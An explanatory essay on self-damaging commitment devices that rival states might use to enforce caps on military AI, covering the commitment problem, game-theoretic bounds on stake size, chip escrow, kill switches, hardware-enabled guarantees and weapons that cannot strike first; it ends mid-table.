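# Binding agreements through AI systems that can damage their own side

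## What is a self-damaging commitment device?

A self-damaging commitment device is an automated system that harms its owner's assets if the owner breaks an agreed term. Rivals might use one when no court has authority over them and they have little reason to trust each other. Suppose two states agree to cap their military AI programmes at a fixed amount of computing power. Each connects an automated system to the power supply of its own key data centres. If a state exceeds the cap, its own system cuts the power to those sites without any action by the other state. Before the deal takes effect, each side's engineers examine the other's system to confirm that it will work.

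No government would normally want such a switch in its own buildings. The argument for it starts from a problem that treaties between rivals have always had.

### The commitment problem

War is expensive, and states know this before they fight. Suppose a territory is worth 100 to each of two states, A and B. If they fight, A has a 60% chance of winning all of it, and each side loses 10 from the war itself. Fighting is then worth 50 to A and 30 to B, so any division that gives A between 50 and 70 leaves both better off than a war. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) showed that such a range exists under very broad conditions. This raises the question of why two governments that can both work this out ever fail to settle.

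Fearon found two answers that he thought convincing even for rational leaders. One is that each side has private knowledge of its own strength and resolve, and a motive to misrepresent both. The other is the commitment problem, in which rivals fail to reach a deal that both would prefer because one of them would later gain by breaking it and cannot show that it will not. He illustrates this with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than fight face to face. Without a sheriff, they may not get peace, because neither can convincingly promise not to shoot the other in the back. Expecting to meet again every day does not help, because a gunslinger who has been killed cannot retaliate.

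States face the same problem when one of them is growing stronger. Suppose A is weak this year and will be strong next year. B could attack now, while its chances are good, so to prevent an attack A has to offer B a good share for many years to come. But next year A will be able to demand more, and B, by then the weaker side, will do better to give in than to fight. Both can foresee this, so B expects to receive in later years only what a strong A would concede anyway. If that is too little, B attacks now. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) identifies the same mechanism in preventive wars, pre-emptive strikes and disputes over territory that itself confers military strength. In each, bargaining can break down when power shifts by more than the surplus the two sides would share by avoiding war.

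Powell's algebra gives a feel for the size of shift involved. Let *d* be the fraction of the prize that a war would destroy, and Δ the rise in A's chance of winning from one round of bargaining to the next. If both sides care enough about the future, B prefers to fight at once whenever

Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*.

If war would destroy a tenth of the prize, a rise of about 11 percentage points in A's chance of winning is enough to make B prefer war now. If it would destroy a third, the rise must be 50 points, and if it would destroy half, no rise is large enough. So on these assumptions, the prospect of a very destructive war deters even a state in steep decline. This is partly because A will still find war costly next year, when it is stronger, and will avoid it by leaving B something.

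Advanced AI puts that last assumption in doubt. A LessWrong essay, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, puts the chance above 50% that a state which alone developed superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would gain a decisive advantage, meaning a lead so large that it could impose its will on rivals and keep doing so. Such a state would lose little by fighting and could ignore every treaty it had signed. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) says it is unclear whether such a lead is possible, but points out that rivals may act on the fear of it. Even without war, that fear can start a race in which each state breaks the cap because it is afraid of being the only one to keep it.

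Fearon's account suggests that better diplomacy would not solve this problem, because the states in his model understand each other's motives perfectly and still cannot settle. His example is 1914, when German and Austrian leaders feared the growth of Russian power. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but a stronger Russia would have pushed harder there whatever its leaders had intended, and the promise was so clearly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. In Fearon's view, this made Berlin more willing to risk war but did not alone cause it. Patell and Guest stress that real governments' promises are also weak because leaders change, and so do the aims of those who stay. Even an accurate reading of a government's current intentions may therefore be a poor guide to what it would do with much more power.

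### The power to bind oneself

The rising state also loses, because its rival may attack it. Fearon remarks that the rising state can therefore have reason to give away or limit some of its new strength. The economist Schelling (1956) had already made the general point in *An Essay on Bargaining* that "the power to bind oneself" can be an advantage.

His example is a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants to get it for $16,000. Saying he won't pay more doesn't help, because the seller knows he would. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 for a house he values at $20,000, and the seller can see that he would walk away. The bet makes the buyer worse off if he pays more than $16,000, but he gains from it because he never does.

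In that example, the forfeit puts pressure on the seller. A forfeit can also support a promise, and Schelling's example of this is the "right" of corporations to be sued. Nobody wants a lawsuit, but a firm that no one could sue would struggle to borrow money or sign a contract. A promise is a credible commitment when others have good reason to believe that its maker will keep it when the time comes. The prospect of a loss gives them that reason because it changes what the maker will want to do then.

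Schelling saw that the bet on the house has a weakness. The seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer, and the third party has every reason to accept, because they collect nothing if the sale falls through. A device that only causes damage doesn't have this weakness. Nobody collects the loss when a data centre goes dark, so there is nobody to pay for a release. The owner is still a problem, because at that moment they will badly want to stop the machine.

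Some of the essay's examples already take the decision out of human hands. Trucks carried signs saying that the driver could not control the alarm and lock, and bank vaults had time locks. A robber gains nothing by threatening someone who cannot open the lock. In another example, closer to arms control, two countries that want to keep an island free of military use may have to destroy its usefulness, which means taking the full loss at the start. A self-damaging device makes the loss conditional, so an owner who keeps the deal should lose only the cost of the equipment and some freedom of action.

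The idea originated outside arms control. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* (1993), Schelling recalled that it came to him in graduate school, while he was reading reviews of a book on game theory, and that he then saw it confirmed during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations before he wrote it up.

### The parts of the device

The stake is the asset that the device would destroy, lock or forfeit. For the two states with capped programmes, it is the use of their key data centres. The stake has to be worth more to its owner than what the owner would gain from a breach. This is hard to meet if the gain might be a decisive advantage.

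The trigger is the rule that determines whether a breach has occurred, together with the sensors and judgement that feed it. Under a cap on computing power, the rule might be a maximum electrical load, measured by meters on the supply lines. Schelling argued that a threatened penalty should leave as little room for discretion as possible. If the rule is vague, both sides may find it convenient to agree that a breach never happened. The temptation is stronger with a self-damaging device, because the party that would suffer the penalty also houses the equipment.

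The next part is the executing mechanism, which does the harm, such as a relay that opens a circuit or software that locks a set of chips. It has to act without a new decision by the owner, because a mechanism that waits for the head of government to confirm the order does not solve the commitment problem.

The fourth part is the means of inspection. Schelling called such a commitment a needless surrender of flexibility unless the other side can see and understand it. A secret device exposes its owner to harm without reassuring anyone. In mutual inspection, each side examines the other's device before and during the deal to confirm that it will carry out the agreed terms. Inspectors also have to look for an override, which is any way for the owner to stop or alter the device after making the deal.

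Even a device built in good faith can fire when its owner has kept the deal (a false alarm) or fail to fire when its owner has broken it (a missed breach). A state deciding whether to install one will worry mostly about false alarms, and its rival mostly about missed breaches, so the two will tend to argue for different settings.

A self-damaging commitment device does not strictly require AI, since a meter and a relay could enforce a simple cap. AI matters to the trigger when recognising the forbidden act takes interpretation, as with a "first strike", which no single sensor can detect. The owner's own AI systems may also be what it stands to lose.

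### How it differs from other ways of enforcing a deal

The most familiar deterrent to cheating is retaliation by the victim. It fails when the cheating state has a decisive advantage, which is the situation that worries rivals most, because that state could disarm the victim or withstand the retaliation. A self-damaging device does not depend on the victim's strength, because it harms the cheating state from within.

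Within a country, courts and police enforce agreements. Great powers have no such enforcer, and they could create one only by giving some body, or some dominant state, enough force to coerce them all. A self-damaging commitment device provides some of this enforcement without concentrating power, because each state holds the means to punish only itself.

Fear of losing its reputation is a weak restraint on a state. Leaders who break public promises may suffer for it at home and abroad, but Patell and Guest doubt that voters would punish a leader for deceiving a foreign adversary to the country's benefit. Foreign governments can punish only a state that still needs them. Patell and Guest think reputation still matters somewhat, since a state might prefer being admired to ruling as a tyrant, but too little to make a promise credible by itself.

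The self-damaging device is most closely related to a system that refuses to break the deal, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. Under such a guarantee, a state's AI systems may lack the dangerous capability, or they may have it and reliably refuse to use it, even on the operator's orders. A rival that could be certain of the guarantee would need no further reassurance, because the breach would be impossible. A self-damaging device has a more modest and perhaps easier aim. It leaves the breach possible but harms the side that commits it. Developers cannot yet make refusal reliable, and users have often drawn out behaviour that the developers meant to prevent. The rival would also have to be sure that no unconstrained system exists elsewhere. Hidden systems are a problem for a self-damaging device too, but the owner still stands to lose its stake if the trigger covers evasion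 and the evasion is discovered.

### From a classification to a proposal

Leskelä's *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* (2020) is an early attempt to place such mechanisms among the alternatives. It is about how advanced AI systems with their own goals could make believable promises to one another in a world where none of them dominates.

| Approach in Leskelä's classification | What would make a promise believable | Main difficulty |
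|---|---|---|
| Transparent architectures | Each system can read how the other works | Systems that come out of large-scale training may stay as opaque as brains |
| Central arbitrator | A far more capable system, built jointly, checks whether a commitment is sincere | Running it may cost more than the deals are worth |
| Networks of trust | Systems vouch for others that they are well placed to understand | It depends on which systems happen to share a design or a history |
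| Automated mechanisms | A device is simple enough for outsiders to see what it will do | It is inflexible and cannot express complicated terms |
| Strategic delegation | An agent with different incentives acts for its principal | The agent may be as hard to read as the principal |
| Repetition and punishment | A cheat loses later deals or suffers later penalties | Good conduct at low stakes says little about conduct when one side could eliminate the other |

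The self-damaging device is an automated mechanism. Such mechanisms are attractive because the other side has to understand only a machine, which may be quite simple, and not its owner's mind. Leskelä's example is the Soviet nuclear control system that sensor input alone could reportedly trigger. Leskelä notes that Soviet policy was to hardly mention the system to outsiders. Its designers had also apparently neglected to provide a way to inspect it.

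Leskelä is sceptical of self-damaging commitment devices in general. Even with a simple device, the intelligent party is still present and may have arranged the surroundings so that it can cheat. Unforeseen events are also a danger. Weather anomalies, among other things, have led to mistaken near-launches of nuclear weapons. Simple mechanisms also suit destructive threats better than detailed contracts, because most interesting agreements have terms that no crude trigger can represent. These objections seem weaker against a numerical cap than against a vague promise not to abuse an advantage. Having an AI model control the trigger would allow richer terms, but inspectors would then face the opacity that counts against the transparent architectures in the table.

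In February 2026, Patell and Guest described "automatic degradation", the proposal closest to the data-centre case. If credible evidence showed that the United States had carried out a first strike, a mechanism would lock or destroy some of its key assets. Their toy example is a kill switch on the power supply of crucial military data centres. The scheme binds only one state, and it guards against an attack, whereas a cap would limit the programme itself. They leave the question of how several countries might bind themselves together to later research.

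They class automatic degradation among their speculative mechanisms. They think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such a loss of sovereignty today, and far from obvious that it should. They still take the idea seriously because partial reassurance might be enough to keep a rival from starting a preventive war if it is unsure whether the United States will gain a decisive advantage, or would abuse one. Automatic degradation is still only a proposal, as are the mechanisms in Leskelä's classification when applied to advanced AI. There is no public record of any state building a self-damaging device of this kind, or of two states agreeing to inspect each other's.

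## How large must the damage be?

The damage a device does must be large enough to deter a breach, but small enough that the device is worth having despite the risk that it fires by mistake. A simple game with illustrative numbers shows where these two limits lie.

### The two limits

Two states each choose whether to keep a cap on their military AI programmes or break it. A state's payoff is *T* if it breaches while its partner complies, *R* if both comply, *P* if there is no deal and both build freely, and *S* if it complies while its partner breaches. If *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the other does, each state gains by breaching, yet both are better off if both comply than if both build freely. Suppose *T* = 5, *R* = 3, *P* = 1 and *S* = 0.

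Each state now installs a device that does damage *D* to its owner. After a breach, the device fires with probability *q*. If the owner has complied, the probability of a false alarm is *f*. A state whose partner complies can expect *R* − *fD* from complying and *T* − *qD* from breaching, so complying pays when

*D* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*q* − *f*).

If *q* is 0.9 and *f* is 0.05, this gives 2/0.85, or about 2.35. The damage has to be larger than the gain of 2 from cheating because the device misses one breach in ten and harms an owner who complies one time in twenty.

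The upper limit comes from the decision to join. A state that stays out gets *P*, and a state that joins and complies can expect *R* − *fD*, so joining pays when

*D* ≤ (*R* − *P*)/*f*.

Here the upper limit is 2/0.05, or 40. Any stake between about 2.35 and 40 therefore works, but a state is better off near the bottom of the range. Its expected loss from false alarms rises from 0.15 at *D* = 3 to 2 at *D* = 40, which is the deal's entire value to the state. The probability *f* also has to cover the whole life of the deal. A device with a 1% chance of a false alarm each year has a chance of nearly 10% over ten years, which would cut the upper limit to about 21.

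A state may also fear that its partner is already cheating. Complying then brings *S* − *fD* and breaching brings *P* − *qD*, so complying is still the better choice when

*D*(*q* − *f*) ≥ *P* − *S*.

With these payoffs, a stake of about 1.18 is enough, so any device that meets the first condition also meets this one. A state then has no reason to break the cap for fear of being the only one to keep it. If keeping the cap alone were disastrous, with *S* at −5, the stake would have to be about 7. A stake of 5 would then keep both states compliant as long as each trusted the other to comply, but if that trust failed, both would do better to breach.

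Now suppose that a successful breach is worth 50, because it might bring a decisive advantage. The gain from cheating is 47, and the damage has to exceed 47/0.85, or about 55. Joining still pays only up to 40. No stake both deters the breach and leaves the deal worth joining, and offering a larger one only makes the false alarms more expensive. What would help is a more accurate device. Combining the two limits shows that an acceptable stake exists only if

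*q*/*f* ≥ (*T* − *P*)/(*R* − *P*).

In the first case, the device must be twice as likely to fire after a breach as after compliance. In the second, it must be 24.5 times as likely, but this device is only 18 times as likely. If false alarms fell from 5% to 3%, a narrow range of stakes would work, from about 54 to 67. But if the breach were worth 500, the false-alarm rate would have to be below 0.4%, and the stake would have to be worth several hundred times what the whole deal adds. Few states would own an asset that valuable, and even fewer would connect it to such a device.

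The limits apply to each state separately, so the two stakes need not match. If one state is further ahead and would gain 20 from a breach, it has to put up at least 20, while its partner can still put up 2.35. The leading state may well call that unfair, but if it only matched its partner's stake, it would still gain by cheating.

### When the rival cannot see intentions

So far, both states have known all the payoffs. In practice, a state watching a rival pull ahead does not know how much that rival would like to dominate it. Patell and Guest model this as a signalling game, in which one player knows something about itself that the other has to infer. State A is on course for a decisive advantage. It is either restrained, and would gain nothing by dominating state B, or aggressive, and would gain *V_D*. B knows only the probability of each type. The game then has three steps.

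1. A accepts a penalty *m*, which it will suffer only if it later exploits its advantage.
2. B sees the penalty and decides whether to start a preventive war. A war costs each side *c* and ends the game.
3. If B has held back, A gains its advantage and decides whether to exploit it. If it does, B loses *V_B*, which is more than a war would have cost, and A gets *V_D* − *m* if it is aggressive or −*m* if it is restrained. If A does not exploit the advantage, both get zero.

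Working backward, we start at the last step, where a restrained A has no reason to exploit its advantage. An aggressive A holds back only if *V_D* − *m* is zero or less, so the penalty must be at least as large as the gain from dominance. B can work this out in advance, and if the penalty is that large, B has no reason to attack whichever type it faces. Both types of A accept the penalty at the first step, since refusing would bring a war and accepting does them no harm as long as they show restraint. The condition for both types to show restraint, *m* ≥ *V_D*, is the lower limit from the first game with *V_D* in place of *T* − *R* and a device that never makes a mistake.

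B cannot infer A's intentions from A's acceptance of the penalty. An aggressive A accepts as readily as a restrained one, because it also wants to avoid being attacked before it is strong. If the penalty is 40 and the gain from exploiting its advantage is 47, an aggressive A will sign, wait, and then exploit its advantage for a net gain of 7. The penalty must therefore be large enough to make A's intentions irrelevant, and in this model a penalty that falls slightly short achieves nothing.

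Patell and Guest do find one variant in which the penalty separates the two types. In it, an aggressive A also fears leaving its advantage unused, perhaps because B might catch up, and considers this worse than a war now. A penalty of at least *V_D* + *c* then makes it prefer to refuse the device and fight, so only restrained states accept. With a gain of 47 and a war cost of 10, the penalty would have to be at least 57. B would learn A's type, but would have to fight a war whenever A was aggressive.

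The threat of war helps the device in one way, because a state that expects to be attacked if it refuses will accept a larger stake. In the first game, no acceptable stake existed when a breach was worth 50, because a state could always stay out and get 1. Suppose the device in the signalling game has the same error rates as before, 0.9 and 0.05, and the loss from war is 10. Deterring a gain of 47 still takes a stake of about 55, but A will now accept a stake of up to 200, the point at which its expected loss from false alarms equals its loss from war. Whether a state will risk a large stake therefore depends heavily on what it thinks will happen without one.

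### Why the loss must depend on conduct

A government might prefer to reassure its rivals with a visible sacrifice now, such as scrapping some of its data centres, and leave its later choices unrestricted. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) classified the costs a state can take on to make itself believed by whether the state bears them now or later and whether their size depends on what it does next. His examples concern threats to fight. The last column of the table gives Patell and Guest's result for promises of restraint.

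| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Depends on later conduct? | Example for a threat | Can it secure restraint? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now | No | Building a nuclear base in a country it promises to defend | No |
| Instalment | Later | No | Maintaining that base over the years | No |
| Reducible | Now, with a chance to offset the cost later | Yes | Building civilian shelters, which pay off only in a war | Yes, if at least *V_D* |
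| Tied hands | Later | Yes | Staking the government's reputation on a public threat | Yes, if at least *V_D* |

Sunk costs fail, whether A bears them all at once or in instalments, because an aggressive state will make any sacrifice that a restrained one will. Suppose that B will attack unless A first makes a sacrifice of size *m*, which A never gets back. A restrained A will sacrifice up to 10 to avoid a war in which it would lose 10. An aggressive A will sacrifice up to 57, because it also gets the chance to gain 47 later. The sacrifice also doesn't change what A will want to do afterwards, since A has lost *m* whether or not it exploits its advantage.

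Sunk costs can work better for threats than for promises of restraint. A state that cares a great deal about a territory will usually give up more to prove it than a state that is bluffing. But when states promise restraint, the least trustworthy state has the most to gain from being believed.

*Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) shows how even a very small cost can convey information about a state's resolve, although the state bears that cost regardless of what it does later. In the paper's model, a state fixes a rule before it knows how much it will care about a future dispute. The rule, which could be a law or an automated system, later turns the state's actual resolve into a visible action, such as an expensive military alert. The small cost is informative because the state cannot depart from the rule. If high resolve is likely enough, the best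 rule has the state take the costly action when its resolve is low and do nothing when its resolve is high.

Something similar might work for promises, if a state fixed the rule before it knew its own future intentions and a law or machine could then read those intentions reliably. Reading intentions reliably looks very hard. Even if it were possible, B would learn what A intended, but an aggressive A would have no added reason to behave differently.

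A self-damaging device is a case of tied hands. Assets that A deposits with a third party and gets back if it keeps the agreement are a reducible cost. In Patell and Guest's model, the minimum size is the same for the device's damage and the deposit. If B attacks anyway, A loses the deposit on top of its losses from the war, whereas a device would not yet have done any damage.

Quek also tested how people judge the four kinds. In December 2017 he gave 1,707 American adults a short scenario in which one country threatens another with war over a piece of territory. The threat carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 was extremely costly, and respondents rated from 0 to 6 how likely the country was to carry it out. For tied hands, the average rating was 4.45 with no cost, 4.18 with a low cost and 4.91 with a high one, and the difference between no cost and a low cost was not significant.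 For reducible costs, the average rose from 3.11 to 4.04 to 4.95. A high sunk cost raised the average rating from 3.42 to 4.27.

The participants were members of the public judging threats between imaginary countries, so the results are a weak guide to how a government would judge a rival's promise. Still, they give some reason to suspect that a self-damaging device with little at stake might create no trust, rather than a small amount. A deposit that the owner recovers by keeping its promise may create more trust when the stake is small, although Quek did not establish why.

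### When intentions change

Patell and Guest add changes of leaders and aims to their model by letting a restrained A turn aggressive with probability *p* before it gains its advantage. If B holds back, its expected loss is *p* times *V_B*. If it attacks, it loses *c*. So B holds back only if

*p* ≤ *c*/*V_B*.

Suppose that B would lose 10 in a preventive war and 100 if A dominated it. B will tolerate a 10% chance that A's intentions turn bad. If B puts the chance at 20%, its expected loss from holding back is 20, so it attacks even though it believes that A means well today.

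This condition assumes that if A turns aggressive, it will exploit its advantage, which is true only if the penalty is too small to deter it. With a penalty of at least *V_D*, even an aggressive new government would hold back. But *V_D* measures how much a particular set of leaders values dominance, and their successors may value it more. Patell and Guest suggest that a rival may expect A to want dominance more as it gets closer to achieving it. The two sides would therefore have to set the penalty high enough to deter the most ambitious government that might plausibly inherit the advantage, and that penalty could be much larger than the present government thinks reasonable.

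The chance of aggression that B would tolerate, *c*/*V_B*, depends heavily on the cost of preventive war. If *c* were 80 instead of 10, B would tolerate an 80% chance. The higher figure may be more realistic against a nuclear-armed rival. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with the other over seemingly harmless activity in data centres, and they doubt that an attack would reliably end the other side's programme. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a state might do so again if its rival's AI were plainly improving itself rapidly.

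### If the prize is a decisive advantage

The main objection to self-damaging devices is that no state can put enough at risk to deter itself from breaking an agreement. A decisive advantage might be worth more to a state than everything it now owns. The assets at risk would also lose value by the time they were needed as a deterrent, because a state whose economy AI had transformed could easily replace them. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could do before gaining such an advantage that would bind it afterwards.

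If the gain is that large and everybody knows it, the objection succeeds. In the signalling game, a stake of 99 restrains nobody when the known gain is 100. One can reply that the gain may be smaller, and that rivals do not know how large it is.

Much depends on whether AI could overcome nuclear deterrence. Fearon doubts that it could. In his chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he argues that a state able to destroy some of an attacker's cities would remain dangerous to invade, even with swarms of AI-enabled drones. He adds that the state would have many ways to keep that ability, including smuggling weapons into cities in advance. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), Pimpale argues that a large lead in AI could undermine the certainty of retaliation on which deterrence rests. Others worry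 that AI could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that nothing gets through. Rendall and colleagues, who review these arguments, think the outcome is very hard to predict. They suggest that humans guessing what a superintelligence could do to a nuclear deterrent might be like gorillas guessing how humans could defeat them.

The size of the lead matters too. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that AI far ahead of a rival's might bring a decisive advantage, while the same AI only slightly ahead would not. The lead would have to be large and open up quickly. A breach that left the rival a few months behind might then be worth about as much as the 5 in the first example, and a modest stake could deter it.

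Even a state with such a lead might lose a lot by using it. Delaney distinguishes an advantage that makes victory nearly certain from one that also lets the state win with almost no losses. A state with only the first kind would still have to divert resources from its own rapid growth and give up trade with the country it subdued. If some of that country's warheads survived, the state would also risk its own cities. These losses reduce the gain that the stake has to match.

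The danger of losing control of the AI also reduces the stake needed to deter a breach. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models states that weigh the benefit of winning a race against the chance that the winner's superintelligence causes a catastrophe, and takes 15% as an estimate of that risk. Suppose a breach is worth 50 if it goes well but has a 15% chance of ending in a disaster that the state rates at −200. Its expected value falls to 12.5, so a stake of about 11 is enough to deter it, well below the limit of 40. This helps only if leaders believe in the danger. Even then, in one situation the model describes, both states accept that a race will probably end in ruin but still race because they fear a rival's lead more.

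The second reply is that B's decision depends on probabilities, which is why Patell and Guest think partial reassurance might be enough. Suppose B sees a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 60% chance that A will get it if so, and a 50% chance that A would then use it. Multiplied together, these give a 15% chance of domination. If B would lose 100 units from domination and 10 from a preventive war, it attacks. If A's device lowers the chance that A would use its advantage to 30%, the chance of domination falls to 9% and B holds back.

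A stake smaller than the largest possible gain could have this effect if B is unsure how much A's leaders would value dominance. Some aggressive governments might value it at 30 and others at 300, and a stake of 50 would restrain the first kind. B might also expect to catch up within a few years, so the device would have to work only until then.

Informed observers are unsure what rivals fear and how they would react. Delaney estimates about a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If China did expect that, he estimates about a 60% chance that it would take action serious enough to delay American AI by at least six months, ranging from cyberattacks to nuclear strikes. These are one analyst's rough estimates, but they suggest that some rivals could be close enough to the threshold for a moderate change in their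 beliefs to matter.

One reason not to rely too heavily on this reply is that the uncertainty may disappear when reassurance matters most. If A's AI were clearly pulling far ahead, B would have less doubt about whether a decisive advantage was possible and who would get it. In the example, raising both of those probabilities to 90% increases the chance of domination from 9% to 24%, even with the device in place, and B attacks after all.

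The other reason is that partial reassurance can prevent a war without making the promise reliable. In the calm version of the example, B still faces a 9% chance of losing 100. B accepts that risk because war looks worse, but an A whose leaders value dominance at 300 will still exploit its advantage and accept the damage. The reply therefore supports using the device to discourage a preventive attack much more strongly than it supports trusting the device to stop a state that is about to gain a decisive advantage. To stop such a state, the device would have to act while a breach was still worth little.

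## What would be put at risk, and how?

A device can restrain an ambitious state only if the damage comes quickly and still matters to an owner whose power is growing. Whether it does depends on what the stake is, where it is and who can reach it. Whoever holds the stake might also refuse to damage it after a breach, or damage it when there has been none.

### Chips in another country

A state could house many of its AI chips in a country it has little control over, and keep using them remotely to train and run its models. If the state broke the deal, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. Patell and Guest propose this as a form of escrow, in which a third party holds an asset that the owner forfeits by breaking its promise.

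Chips have an advantage over money as a deposit because they can stay abroad indefinitely. An aggressive state could deposit money, wait for the repayment date and attack the next day. A state that can still use its chips while they are abroad has less reason to ask for them back. Patell and Guest also consider returning the deposit a fixed time after the owner reaches some threshold in AI development. That would give rivals a period of relative safety to negotiate a settlement or catch up.

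The deposit would deter its owner less as AI made the owner richer, so Patell and Guest suggest increasing it as the economy grows, or depositing things that AI cannot make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts. Artefacts might keep their value, but a government seems unlikely to give up dominance to get them back. If the deposit were chips, the owner would have to keep sending newer ones because chips age quickly.

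The owner might also take the chips back by force. To prevent this, the host could destroy them as soon as it saw an attack begin, so the owner would have to attack its victim and the host at the same time. But the host's government would still have to decide to provoke a state that had just shown its strength.

Hostage holders have backed down from their threats before. Friedman recounts in *The Hostage Problem* how King Stephen of England held young William Marshal to guarantee the conduct of the boy's father, John. John broke his word and prepared for a siege. When Stephen threatened to kill William, John replied that he still had the hammer and anvil to forge more sons. Stephen could not bring himself to kill the boy.

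### Automatic degradation

Automatic degradation, the kill-switch scheme, needs no host because the owner keeps the assets at home. A first strike triggers it. Patell and Guest use "first strike" for any attack, nuclear or not, designed to prevent or severely limit retaliation. They compare the scheme to an escrow in which the mechanism is the third party.

The proposed assets are AI systems, weapons and financial infrastructure. Shutting down the data centres that run a state's military AI would punish it for a breach and could also reduce what it gains, because it might need them to exploit the breach. If half of the expected gain depended on those data centres, the state would lose that half as well as the centres themselves. Disabling weapons has a similar effect, but it also exposes the owner to attack, including by states that had no part in the deal. Generals would therefore have good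 reason to fear a false alarm. Damaging payment systems would hurt the whole economy but do little to slow a military campaign already under way.

Patell and Guest say that a non-automatic switch of this kind may already exist because of hacking groups such as Volt Typhoon. American agencies say this group works for the Chinese state and has gained lasting access to critical US infrastructure. Such access gives a rival some power to do damage, but it reassures nobody, because no agreed rule limits when the rival may use it.

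A drawback of keeping the assets at home is that the owner has every opportunity to disconnect the mechanism or build replacements outside it.

### Rules built into chips

A third approach puts the terms of the deal into the chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a second processor, through which all data and instructions pass. This "guarantee processor" could issue signed statements about what the chip had done. It could also block work that broke a set of rules, such as a training run that used more than an agreed amount of computing power.

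How tightly this binds the owner depends on who can change the rules. In the proposal, either the owner alone or a quorum of states could change them. If any change before a certain date needed the rival's approval, the owner could not revoke the rules by itself until then.

Petrie and colleagues also suggest that the processor could require a software update regularly, for example every three months, and block the chip if none arrived. This would keep the system's rules and security up to date. But if updates needed the rival's approval, the rival could shut down an honest owner's data centres within three months by withholding that approval. The two sides could reduce this danger by agreeing in advance on some ordinary work that the chips would always be allowed to do.

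In normal use, a chip of this kind does no damage. It prevents a breach by stopping a forbidden training run from starting. The owner risks losing the chip itself by trying to break into its enclosure. Tampering erases the chip's secret keys, including the one it uses to sign statements, and the designers could add microscopic fuses that blow and leave it permanently useless.

Petrie and colleagues keep this response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can set it off remotely. This protects the owner from sabotage, but it means the fuses cannot serve as a penalty for a breach elsewhere, such as in a secret data centre with ordinary chips. To cover that case, the rules would have to make the chips stop working when evidence of the breach arrived.

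No state could install such chips today. In April 2025, Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version was feasible, but they expected early versions to compromise on security and how complex the rules could be. Some parts already existed. For example, Nvidia's chips could encrypt data in hardware, but not yet for work spread across several chips. In February 2026, Patell and Guest were still citing the designers' estimate that the technology might take "several years" to develop.

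Harack, Trager and colleagues similarly conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states cannot yet verify detailed rules on data-centre computing, but could within a few years if they made a serious effort. Their estimate covers only whether a state could show that it had complied, and adding a penalty would take further work.

### Weapons that cannot strike first

Active shields are weapons with built-in limits on offensive use. Patell and Guest take the idea from work the engineer Eric Drexler published in 1987. In the purest form, the weapon can fire only after an adversary has attacked. Like an AI system that refuses to break the deal, an active shield prevents a breach instead of punishing it. The state puts nothing at risk, so nobody has to work out how much its leaders would value dominance.

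The drawback is that the limits have to cover a large part of the arsenal, because a state with some active shields and many ordinary weapons could attack with the ordinary ones. By contrast, a threat to a few data centres could deter an attack with any weapon, as long as the trigger detected the attack.

An active shield also has to recognise an attack, and both sides have reasons to deceive it. The owner could fake an attack on itself to unlock the weapons, and an adversary could hide a real one to keep them locked. In negotiations, each side would be tempted to argue for criteria it secretly knew how to fool. Patell and Guest think that a limit based on location would be easier to agree on. A missile that disabled itself on entering a rival's airspace would only have to detect its own location. But it would be useless for retaliation, so this limit suits weapons meant for defence close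 to home.

Permissive action links, the locks that stop anyone from firing a nuclear weapon without authorisation, are a partial precedent. They restrain individuals but leave the state free to use the weapon, so they show that locking a weapon is practical, but not that a government could lock itself out. Verification is another obstacle. Harack and colleagues expect only limited verification of rules on AI-enabled weapons even after five years of serious effort, partly because militaries guard the details closely. Even so, Patell and Guest point out that imperfect shields could help if they made a first strike likely to fail and a defence likely to succeed.

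### Destroying the stake or handing it over

A device can destroy the stake or give it to the other side. The owner loses the same amount either way, so the deterrent is equally strong. But transferring the stake makes false alarms less wasteful. If two states have identical devices and value each other's assets as highly as their own, each can expect its gains from the other's false alarms to equal its losses from its own.

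Having the stakes change hands removes the upper limit on their size. In the earlier example of a breach worth 50, deterrence required a stake of about 55, but neither state would accept more than 40 because of the risk of false alarms. If the stakes changed hands instead, both states could accept 56.

Economists have found a similar advantage in trade. In *Credible Commitments* (1983), Williamson studied a buyer who orders goods that a supplier can make cheaply only by first investing in specialised equipment. If the buyer cancels, the supplier loses that investment. The buyer can reassure the supplier by offering a "hostage", an asset that the buyer forfeits by cancelling. He set out the model again in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985).

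Suppose that the goods may turn out to be worth anything from 0 to 100 to the buyer, with every value equally likely. The equipment costs 12, making the goods costs another 20, and the supplier charges just enough to break even on average. With a hostage worth 12 to the buyer, Williamson's formulas give these results:

| What happens to the hostage if the buyer cancels | Price | Buyer accepts the goods if they are worth more than | Buyer's average gain |
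|---|---|---|---|
| There is no hostage | 40 | 40 | 18 |
| The supplier gets it and values it fully | 32 | 20 | 20 |
| Nobody gets it | 36 | 24 | 17 |

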